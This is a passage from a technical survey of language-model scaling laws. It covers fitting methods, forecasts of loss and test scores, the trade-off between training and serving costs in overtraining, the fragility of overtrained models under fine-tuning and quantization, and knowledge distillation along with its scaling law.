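The popular method of fitting a parabola to each valley is also inaccurate when α and β differ, because the valley is then steeper on one side and the parabola's lowest point falls slightly beside the true one. The error grows if the tested sizes are not centred on the best size. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, applied the method to Meta's published measurements for Llama 3. Compared with a direct fit of the formula, it overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 percent. At the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, that error would waste 6.5 percent of the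 training compute, or about $1.4 million.

That large an error in the amount of text wastes little compute, because the valley is shallow near its lowest point. It also makes the model smaller than the optimum, and so cheaper to serve. Czech and colleagues add that developers usually deliberately train their small and medium-sized models on more text than is compute-optimal. The largest models are still often trained close to the optimum.

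Other researchers have changed the formula itself. In DeepMind's version, doubling the text reduces the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models and found that the reduction depends on size. Their law, called Farseer, has the form

L = U(N) + B(N) / D^A(N)

where U, B and A are each a function of model size, of the form exp(p × N^q + r). U is the loss with unlimited text. B and A set how much a shortage of text adds and how quickly more text removes it.

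Farseer's formula has nine constants and DeepMind's has five, so a closer fit to the runs used to derive it is weak evidence that Farseer's is better. Predicting runs outside the fitted range is a fairer test. On six such runs, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters, Farseer's average error was 0.50 percent, compared with 2.68 percent for DeepMind's formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compared how well the two formulas fit data from 117 models trained on computer code and found a much smaller advantage, with an error of 0.82 percent for Farseer and 1.03 percent for DeepMind's formula.

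Under Farseer, the best number of training tokens per parameter rises with the compute budget, and 20 is right only at around 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP. Li and colleagues point out that recent models such as Llama 3.1 use higher ratios (about 39 for the 405-billion-parameter version). This is weak support for Farseer, because developers often exceed the optimum deliberately to reduce serving costs, and Meta's own estimate of the optimum was probably too high.

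The kind of text may also matter. *Scaling Laws for Code* fits the older formula to code and finds exponents of 0.485 for parameters and 0.298 for tokens. The best model size for code would then grow only as C⁰·³⁸, and the number of training tokens as C⁰·⁶². Hoffmann and colleagues, however, had applied the valley method to code and found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best treated as a fair estimate for ordinary web text at moderate compute budgets.

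### When a law cannot be extrapolated

The 20-to-1 rule has had an awkward side effect on the study of scaling. Some researchers now train all their test models at 20 tokens per parameter, or at some other single ratio, and then fit the full formula to the results. If D = kN for every run and the two exponents are equal, the formula becomes

L = E + (A + B / k^α) / N^α

The runs determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately. A large A with a small B fits the runs as well as a small A with a large B. These pairs give nearly the same loss at the tested ratio but very different losses at other ratios. The exponents for language are usually nearly equal, so real fits are close to this case.

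Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, tested how much this matters by training about 1,900 small models. Using four scaling laws and five collections of text, they compared designs that varied model size and the amount of training text independently with designs that kept the two at fixed ratios. The independent designs gave better predictions for unseen models in 97.3 percent of the comparisons.

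Kricheli and colleagues also worked out how widely the ratios must be spread to determine A and B well. Of the 24 published studies they could check, 13 fell short, including three that had used a single ratio. DeepMind's original study easily met the requirement, with 151 ratios between 0.04 and 341. Most of the 13 fell only slightly short, and Kricheli and colleagues describe their fits as still usable, though the split between parameters and text is weakly determined. The experiments used models with at most 77 million parameters, so the size of the effect in large models is uncertain. A developer can probably trust a law fitted at 20 tokens per parameter for a larger model at the same ratio. The law is a poor guide at 200 tokens per parameter, the kind of ratio a developer considers when planning a small model for many users.

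### Forecasting the loss of very large runs

Before spending a large sum on one training run, a lab mainly needs to know whether the trend will hold at that scale. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's final loss. It fitted the curve L = aC^b + c to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, measuring loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any results from it. GPT-4's final loss lay very close to the curve.

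OpenAI published neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, and its chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders can see that the forecast succeeded but can't repeat it. An open project called Marin later ran a similar test and published its models. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of these models, the team registered a forecast for a run with 25 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens and 10²³ FLOP before seeing the result. The forecast used 1/300 of the run's compute and was within 0.2 percent of the final loss.

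Together with the earlier result for GPT-3, this is good evidence that a careful laboratory can predict the loss of a run hundreds or thousands of times larger than its tests, if it keeps the same methods and similar data. But loss doesn't directly measure the working programs and correct answers that customers pay for.

### From loss to useful abilities

OpenAI also tried to forecast how often GPT-4 would write working code. It tested models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automatic checks. The average negative logarithm of the pass rate fell as a power law in compute, and the forecasts were mostly accurate. However, OpenAI had to leave out the 15 hardest problems because small models solve them too rarely to measure a pass rate, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems.

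OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. One example was Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Researchers had already begun to argue about sudden improvements like GPT-3's at adding numbers. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models' scores.

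In 2023 a group led by Rylan Schaeffer replied that many of these jumps were a "mirage" produced by the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts only if all ten are correct. A model that gets each token right 60 percent of the time will get the whole answer right 0.6 percent of the time. At 80 percent per token the figure is 11 percent, and at 95 percent it is 60 percent. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the model's accuracy per token improves steadily.

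This explains some jumps but probably not all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a counterexample in which a transformer must look up information in several steps. Each level of difficulty requires a minimum number of layers, and a model with fewer can't solve the task under any scoring method. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on some tasks starts to improve only once the loss falls below a threshold, even with a smooth measure of success. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, similarly concludes that smoother measures remove some of the jumps but not all.

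Du and colleagues also found that models with the same loss had the same scores regardless of size, as long as they shared the same training text, vocabulary and design. If that held generally, a small model trained for longer could replace a large one without losing ability. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with identical loss differed substantially on other tasks. Post-training widens the differences. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar training compute vary widely in reasoning and in following instructions, so it examines what score is attainable with a given amount of compute.

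### Predicting scores directly

Many forecasts go in two steps, from compute to loss and then from loss to a test score, and the errors of the two steps add up. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss altogether. For models with 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted

−log Q = A / C^α

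where Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests. The curve starts near zero, rises steeply and levels off near 100 percent. The group trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters. It fitted the curve to the cheaper ones and predicted scores on twelve tests for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points, though it was 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a written solution. A factor of 6.7 is also a short distance compared with the thousandfold step in OpenAI's forecast.

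Written answers are harder to predict across larger gaps in compute. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters to study the chance that at least one of several attempts at a mathematics problem succeeds. Forecasts from compute were reliable only if the largest model in the fit was trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. When the researchers instead used the probability that each model gave to a correct written solution, the constants in their law stabilized with models that used 100,000 times less compute than the target, but the forecasts were about as accurate as before.

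Small models fail at hard problems almost every time, so their scores show no trend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues got around this by making the problems easier. They showed the models the opening of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, and varied how much they revealed. Without help, the models in Marin's suite scored close to zero on GSM8K until they had about 10²² FLOP of training. With half the words of the solution visible, models trained with a thousandth of that compute scored above 7 percent.

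More help raised the scores in much the same way as more training compute, so the researchers could fit a single curve to both. In this curve, the score depends on a weighted sum of the amount of help and the logarithm of compute or model size. Setting the help to zero gives a forecast for the original test. Across several model families and three tests (GSM8K, competition mathematics and expert-level exam questions), the median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a standard forecast.

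In van Adrichem and colleagues' most detailed test, a second model that was given the solution helped choose each token. Using runs of at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they predicted the GSM8K score of Marin's 10²³ FLOP model to within 3 points of the actual 25.9 percent. A standard forecast from the same runs was 13 points too low. All their methods need a worked solution or a stronger model to supply the hints, so a laboratory can't yet use them to forecast whether its next model will solve problems that nobody has solved.

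## Why serving costs favour smaller models trained for longer (2023–2026)

The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not count the cost of running the finished model. That mattered little while language models had few users. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and developers soon had to plan for daily use. A popular model can process billions of tokens a day, and each token takes about 2N FLOP for a model with N parameters. A smaller model that costs more to train may therefore cost less in total over its lifetime.

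Developers can make a smaller model match the loss of a larger one by overtraining it, which means training it on more tokens than is compute-optimal. Meta gave lower running costs as a motive for its first LLaMA models in 2023. Later that year, researchers at Databricks began to work out how far developers should overtrain their models.

### Adding the served tokens to the bill

DeepMind had fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fixed the loss and looked for the lowest compute, counting both training and use:

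total compute = 6ND + 2NS

S is the number of tokens that the model will read and write for users over its lifetime. Many pairs of N and D reach the chosen loss, and the developer wants the cheapest pair. With DeepMind's formula for the loss, the cheapest pair satisfies

α × A / N^α = (1 + S / 3D) × β × B / D^β

If nobody uses the model, S is zero and this reduces to the Chinchilla condition. As S grows, the best model has more loss from limited parameters and less from limited text, so it is smaller and trains for longer. The factor in brackets is 2 when S = 3D, the point at which serving has taken as much arithmetic as training. The equations have no general algebraic solution for N and D, so Sardana and colleagues solved them numerically.

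The method assumes that a developer can forecast demand before training and that two models with the same loss will get the same amount of use. Sardana and colleagues note that the smaller model may get more use because it answers faster.

### A worked example

The constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give a loss of about 1.97 for a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The model's limited size adds 0.082 to the loss, and its limited training text adds 0.075. Halving the model to 35 billion parameters raises the part from limited size to 0.104. To reach the same loss, the developer must reduce the part from limited text to 0.053, which takes 2.6 times as much text, about 3.6 trillion tokens.

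Training the smaller model takes 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 5.9 × 10²³, an increase of about 1.8 × 10²³, but each served token takes 70 billion FLOP instead of 140 billion. The saving of 70 billion FLOP per token offsets the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion served tokens, or around 500 days at 5 billion tokens a day.

The same calculation works for other sizes. All the models below have the same predicted loss, and the last four columns are in units of 10²³ FLOP:

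| Parameters | Training tokens | Training only | With 1 trillion served tokens | With 10 trillion | With 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 | 7.3 | 19.9 | 145.9 |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 6.2 | 7.2 | 16.2 | 106.2 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 77.7 |
| 25 billion | 7.8 trillion | 11.7 | 12.2 | 16.7 | 61.7 |
| 17.5 billion | 29.4 trillion | 30.8 | 31.2 | 34.3 | 65.8 |

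Of these five sizes, 50 billion parameters is the cheapest for 1 trillion served tokens, 35 billion for 10 trillion, and 25 billion for 100 trillion. Halving the model's size takes 2.6 times as much training text, and halving it again takes eight times as much as that.

A model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters cannot reach the target loss with any amount of text, because its limited size alone adds more loss than the target allows. By the same formula, no model with fewer than about 150 billion parameters could match the loss of a compute-optimal model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. Overtraining can make a model of a given quality cheaper to serve, but a laboratory that wants a much lower loss still needs a larger model.

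### From arithmetic to dollars

Sardana and colleagues considered a developer who wants to match the quality of a compute-optimal model with 70 billion parameters and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. They recommended training a model with 41.6 billion parameters on 7.9 trillion tokens, which would reduce the total compute for training and serving by 12 percent. The exact sizes are doubtful because they used DeepMind's faulty constants, which favour long training even when nobody uses the model.

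The saving in money was much larger. When a model writes an answer, the chip spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory for each new token. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50 percent of their peak speed when training a model or reading a user's text, but only 1 percent when writing the answer. At the rental prices of the time, the cheapest model had 21.5 billion parameters and was trained on 27 trillion tokens, which cut the total cost from $51.5 million to $23.8 million.

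One percent is a pessimistic figure, typical of a chip that handles few requests at a time. A busy service can make better use of its chips by processing many users' requests together, so its saving probably lies between the two estimates.

### Whether the formula holds for overtrained models

DeepMind had tested few models beyond about 100 tokens per parameter, and Harm de Vries had suggested that a model below about 30 percent of the compute-optimal size could never catch up, however long it trained. Sardana and colleagues therefore trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters, at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling over the whole range, as did error on a broad collection of tests. However, they trained only the smallest size beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter, and the 6-billion-parameter size only at 20.

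When the researchers fitted DeepMind's formula only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the gains from extra text in longer runs. Even when fitted to all the runs, the formula described the 150-million-parameter model poorly.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, were more optimistic. They rewrote the formula in terms of the compute C and the ratio M = D / N, assuming equal exponents for parameters and text:

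L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η

Here η is half the shared exponent. The term with a comes from limited parameters and grows with the ratio, while the term with b comes from limited text and shrinks with it. As compute grows, the removable loss falls at the same rate whatever the ratio, so overtraining multiplies it by a constant factor. If the shared exponent is 0.36, training at 32 times the best ratio raises the removable loss by about 20 percent. A developer can offset this increase with 2.8 times as much compute, and the resulting model is less than a third of the compute-optimal size.

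Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models on three collections of web text. They fitted the formula to five small runs, only one of them overtrained, and used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 tokens per parameter. Training that model took 300 times as much compute as the five small runs together. The prediction was within 0.7 percent of the actual loss.

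Using a larger set of runs, they could also predict this model's average error on 17 tests to within 3.6 percent. Individual tests were much less predictable. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the prediction for one test was off by 82 percent.

A 0.7 percent error in the loss is small enough to show that overtraining works, but large for a developer choosing a model size. If the true loss of the 35-billion-parameter model in the worked example were 0.01 (half a percent) higher than predicted, the model would need 6.5 trillion training tokens instead of 3.6 trillion, and it would break even after 11 trillion served tokens instead of 2.5 trillion.

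A group at Meta traced part of the error to an assumption that Li and colleagues had already rejected, that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that increasing size and text together lowers the loss more than the separate effects would suggest. They proposed

L = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E

which is DeepMind's formula when k is 1. On two sets of training runs, the average error in predicting longer training than the fit had covered fell from 1.98 to 0.88 percent and from 1.44 to 0.58 percent. If small models gain less from extra text than large ones do, the older formula probably flatters heavily overtrained models, which would fit what Sardana and colleagues saw.

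All these calculations also assume that the extra text is new and equally good. *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026) compared two 850-million-parameter models, one that saw its best text about 10 times and one that saw it about 16 times. Their losses were similar early on, but the model with more repetition improved more slowly later and ended up worse. A standard scaling law fitted to small models trained on repeated text predicted lower losses than larger ones actually reached.

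### How far developers have gone

Developers of open-weight models often publish the number of training tokens, so outsiders can work out the ratios. Sardana and colleagues give the figures for Meta's small models. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives them for Google's Gemma models, and *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) gives them for SmolLM3 and Apertus.

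| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 140 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Gemma 7B | 2024 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 860 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 890 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 2025 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 |
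| Apertus 8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |

The ratio of training tokens to parameters for Meta's smallest models rose more than thirteenfold in about a year. The large models in the same families are much closer to the Chinchilla rule, because developers often train every size on similar amounts of text. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has a ratio of 39.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on which parameters one counts. Kimi K2 has about 480 tokens per active parameter and 16 per total parameter. The 20-to-1 rule comes from dense models, so neither ratio directly measures how overtrained Kimi K2 is.

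The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much extra training compute Meta used to keep Llama 3 8B small. A compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss would have about 34 billion parameters and train on 640 billion tokens. Training it would take 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama 3 8B. The smaller model saves compute overall once it has processed about 11 trillion tokens for users. The true break-even point is probably higher, because the formula is least reliable at such extreme ratios of tokens to parameters.

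When Meta trains an open-weight model, much of this saving goes to the people who download the model and pay to run it themselves. Meta's own serving costs therefore only partly explain why it trains smaller models for longer. Size also determines who can run the model. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3 8B takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single graphics card, while the 34-billion-parameter model would need 68 gigabytes, too much for most people's computers.

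### Several attempts at each question

A developer can also use serving compute to let a model try the same problem several times. If a model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, ten independent attempts have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one correct answer. With the same compute, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts. Roberts and colleagues asked which model a developer should train if it will make repeated attempts at each problem.

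They set one limit on training compute, 6ND, and another on serving compute, 2Nk, where k is the number of attempts. Their first law adds a term to DeepMind's formula:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

L is now the average negative logarithm of the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If the developer uses the whole serving budget, k equals the budget divided by 2N. The last term then grows with N, because a larger model can make fewer attempts. This moves the optimum towards smaller models, which can train on more text for the same training compute.

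Their second law predicts the success rate directly and allows some questions to be harder than others. Suppose a model solves half the questions 20 percent of the time and never solves the rest. Ten attempts would solve 45 percent of the questions, because extra attempts don't help with the half it never solves. If all questions were equally hard and the average success rate were the same 10 percent, ten attempts would solve 65 percent.

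Roberts and colleagues fitted both laws to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Of these, 85 came from Porian and colleagues' study of the Chinchilla rule, and Roberts and colleagues added 21 overtrained ones. According to both laws, models should be much smaller and trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. To test the extrapolation, they fitted the laws to the 85 older models alone and predicted the results of the 21 overtrained ones. The average error was 2.8 percent for the first law and 8.4 percent for the second, and both were somewhat too optimistic.

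They also compared models given the same training compute and the same serving compute. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing a passage's last word, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters could make 27 attempts and succeeded 49.9 percent of the time. The best model from the Chinchilla range had 455 million parameters, could make only two attempts and succeeded 27.3 percent of the time. The overtrained models scored higher on all eight tasks, though both models did poorly on some. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the overtrained model scored 0.14 percent and the Chinchilla model 0.07 percent.

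This is fairly good evidence that a developer planning for repeated attempts should choose a smaller model, but much weaker evidence about how small. Roberts and colleagues extrapolated their curves to 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 400,000 times the compute of their largest runs. They also chose tasks simple enough for tiny models, whereas customers may want answers to problems that a small model would almost never solve.

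Their score also counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct. This measure suits programming, where a developer can run tests to find the attempt that works, but a user who gets 27 different answers to a medical question still has to pick one. The study covers only independent attempts, while reasoning models usually spend their extra compute on longer answers. Roberts and colleagues plan to test larger models and use a more realistic estimate of serving costs.

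### Harder to fine-tune

An overtrained model may have an excellent loss after pretraining but still make a worse product. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open model whose developers had saved copies at many points during training. The researchers fine-tuned these copies to follow instructions by training them further on a smaller set of examples. The copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was 2 to 3 percent worse on several tests, at about the level of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion.

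The researchers then trained much smaller models and added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. At first the benefit of more text outweighed this growing fragility, but past a certain point further training made the damaged model worse. OLMo-1B's performance after fine-tuning began to decline when pretraining went beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter. A version with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter.

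The amount of text may be only part of the cause. The learning rate had been falling during pretraining, so the copies trained on more text had also reached lower rates. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, studied SmolLM3, whose developers had kept the rate constant for most of the run. Fine-tuning did about the same damage to copies saved throughout the constant phase, but the damage rose suddenly when the rate began to fall. The researchers think a low rate lets the model settle where small changes to its parameters have larger effects. They acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational and comes from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

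Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and the ones trained on more text were still more fragile. So the length of training probably matters too, at least in very small models.

Developers can reduce the problem by fine-tuning with a lower learning rate, which preserves more of what the model learned in pretraining. They can also change the pretraining itself, and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends leaving out the final decrease in learning rate. When Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned their models on three tasks, the best ratio of tokens to parameters fell somewhat but stayed well above 20.

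### Harder to compress

Developers often make a model cheaper to run by quantization, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. This saves memory and usually speeds up writing, because the chip has less to fetch for each token. Rounding the parameters also raises the loss, and Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that it does so most in overtrained models. From 465 training runs, they fitted the increase as

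added loss = c × (D^γ₁ / N^γ₂) × e^(−P / γ₃)

where P is the number of bits and the other symbols are constants. Since γ₁ and γ₂ are similar, the added loss grows roughly as a power of the number of tokens per parameter, and it grows exponentially as the developer removes bits. At a high enough ratio, more training makes the compressed model worse. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from more than 1,500 compressed models.

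This could offset some of the gain from overtraining, because people who want a small model often also want to compress it. But Kumar and colleagues had only used models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on up to 26 billion tokens. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues examined published models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, and the learning rate again mattered. In SmolLM3, the damage from 4-bit storage stayed nearly constant over about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply as the learning rate fell.

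They also trained a model with 160 million parameters on amounts of text from about 10 billion to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run. Compression did similar damage in every case. When they repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment with a learning rate that stayed constant until a final decrease, the damage grew more slowly with extra text in one model and did not grow in another. Keeping the learning rate higher reduced the damage, as did averaging the parameters of several copies of a model. A developer who plans for compression from the start can probably avoid much of the loss that Kumar and colleagues predicted, even with a heavily overtrained model.

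## Large models as teachers of smaller ones (2015–2026)

Overtraining a small model brings diminishing returns. A laboratory that already has a large model can also use distillation to help the small model learn more from each token.

In 2006, long before today's chatbots, Rich Caruana and two colleagues showed that a single small model could take over what a large group of models had learned. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean at Google developed a more general method, which they called distillation, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They pointed out that training can use huge amounts of computation and has no deadline, while a model in use has to answer many people quickly and cheaply. Developers therefore have no reason to use the same model for both.

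### Matching the teacher's probabilities

An ordinary training example, such as a photograph labelled "BMW", gives only the right answer. A trained teacher also assigns a probability to every wrong answer. For this photograph, it may give "garbage truck" a very low probability, but still one many times higher than it gives "carrot". The student learns from these ratios which things resemble each other.

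In a language model, the possible answers are tokens. For example, a training text might read "the cat slept on the sofa", and after "the cat slept on the" the teacher might assign a probability of 50 percent to "mat", 30 percent to "sofa" and 20 percent to "floor". Ordinary training pushes the student towards 100 percent for "sofa", while distillation pushes it towards the teacher's probabilities, which it would otherwise have to learn from many similar sentences.

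The loss function combines both aims:

loss = (1 − λ) × (−log q_next) + λ × T² × (−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i, qᵢ is the student's, and q_next is the student's probability for the token that actually came next. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The weight λ ranges from 0 (ordinary training) to 1 (pure imitation). If the student in the example gives "mat" 20 percent, "sofa" 60 and "floor" 20, the imitation part is 1.28. Its lowest possible value is 1.03, reached when the student matches the teacher's probabilities exactly. The difference of 0.25 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

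T is the temperature, which flattens both models' probabilities in the imitation part. A model turns a score z for each token into a probability, and with a temperature the formula is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Raising the temperature T from 1 to 2 changes probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent to about 70, 22 and 7 percent. This helps when the teacher is nearly certain of every answer. For instance, a teacher that recognises handwritten digits may give a particular 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 but a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and that difference may be the useful information. A higher temperature also makes the corrections to the student smaller, which the factor T² offsets.

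On a standard test of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors and a smaller one that made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the larger one's probabilities, it made 74. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the large network had protection against overfitting and the small one, when trained alone, had none. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they corrected the student's general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, although it had seen none in training. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for other digits.

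They also tried the method on a slightly outdated version of the speech recogniser in Android's voice search. One model classified 58.9 percent of short slices of sound correctly, and averaging the predictions of ten models raised this to 61.1 percent. A single student model trained on those averaged predictions reached 60.8 percent, which kept more than 80 percent of the gain and took a tenth of the computation to run.

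### Training on the teacher's written answers

A student can also learn from text that the teacher has written. Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush described this for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). They wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for whole sentences, but there are far too many possible sentences to sum over. So they trained a teacher, had it translate the training set, and trained the student on these translations using the same loss as for human translations.

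*KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in translation, calls this hard distillation and calls matching the teacher's probabilities soft distillation. Hard distillation needs only the teacher's text, so it works with any model that answers questions, including a competitor's. A laboratory can also produce the text in advance and reuse it. Soft distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every step, which a company selling access to a model doesn't have to reveal. It is also simplest when both models have the same vocabulary, because it compares them token by token.

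### Grading what the student writes

A student that trains only on its teacher's answers gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. When it later answers a question alone, an early error can lead it into situations that were absent from its training. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answers. The teacher then reads each answer and computes the probability that it would have given to every token. The reward for a token is

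reward = log (teacher's probability) − log (student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher gives it 5 percent, the reward is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. If the teacher's probability is higher than the student's, the reward is positive and training makes the token more likely.

In this form, the teacher needs to supply only one probability for each token the student generated. The method penalises the student mainly for generating text to which the teacher assigns low probability, and much less for leaving out some of what the teacher might have generated.

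Reinforcement learning usually gives a model one score for a whole attempt, while a teacher model can score every token. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview of recent practice, reports that laboratories all give this as their reason for using on-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores the student's own attempts. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023). Their teacher had trained on school mathematics problems and solved 20.5 percent of a test set. A student of the same size and design started at 14.4 percent and ended above its teacher. Students that learned from their own attempts did better than those that learned from fixed examples.

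### A scaling law for distillation

None of this predicts how good a student a laboratory will get for a given budget. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple fitted a law to predict this, using 697 distillation runs and 73 runs of ordinary training. Their models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They paired teachers and students of many sizes, including teachers smaller than their students, and varied how long each had trained.

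The teacher's size and training text affected the student's loss only through the teacher's own loss. A small teacher that had trained for a long time was as useful as a large one with the same loss. The researchers could therefore write the student's loss, L_S, in terms of the teacher's loss L_T and the student's parameters N_S and tokens D_S:

L_S = L_T + g × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

g = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁)

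L₀ is the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other symbols are fitted constants. A student that imitated the teacher perfectly would have the teacher's loss. The second term is the extra loss from imperfect imitation, and it shrinks as the student gets larger or trains longer. The factor g grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate.

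With the published constants, a student with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens would reach a loss of 2.37 through ordinary training. Teachers of different quality give the following results:

| Teacher's loss | Student's loss |
|---|---|
| 2.40 | 2.42 |
| 2.20 | 2.32 |
| 2.00 | 2.28 |
| 1.70 | 2.25 |
| 1.40 | 2.35 |

The weakest teacher makes the student worse than ordinary training would. The student improves as the teacher's loss falls to about 1.7, then gets worse as that loss falls further. The last two rows are extrapolations, since the formula for ordinary training gives a loss of about 1.9 even for a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

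The law predicted losses to within about 1 percent. Because its second term is always positive, it predicts that a student will have a higher loss than its teacher, but in the experiments students larger than their teachers sometimes had a lower one. This advantage was temporary, and their loss rose back towards the teacher's as they trained on more of its predictions.

Busbridge and colleagues trained students by pure imitation (λ = 1) at a temperature of 1, which worked best at every size they tried. A sentence has many reasonable continuations, so a teacher language model's probabilities are already spread out, and flattening them further loses information. A student trained only on the teacher's most probable token became overconfident, and longer training made this worse. In pretraining, reversing the divergence, as on-policy methods do, raised one student's loss from 2.42 to 2.70.

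### When a better teacher makes a worse student

The upturn in the table's last row is known as the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues explain it with a simplified model in which teacher and student each combine basic patterns and have a limited total weight to divide among them. A teacher with more patterns than the student puts some of its weight on patterns the student can't represent, which leaves less for the ones they share. The student then copies a weaker version of what it could have learned. In this model, the student's error falls until the teacher has as many patterns as the student, and then stays level or rises.

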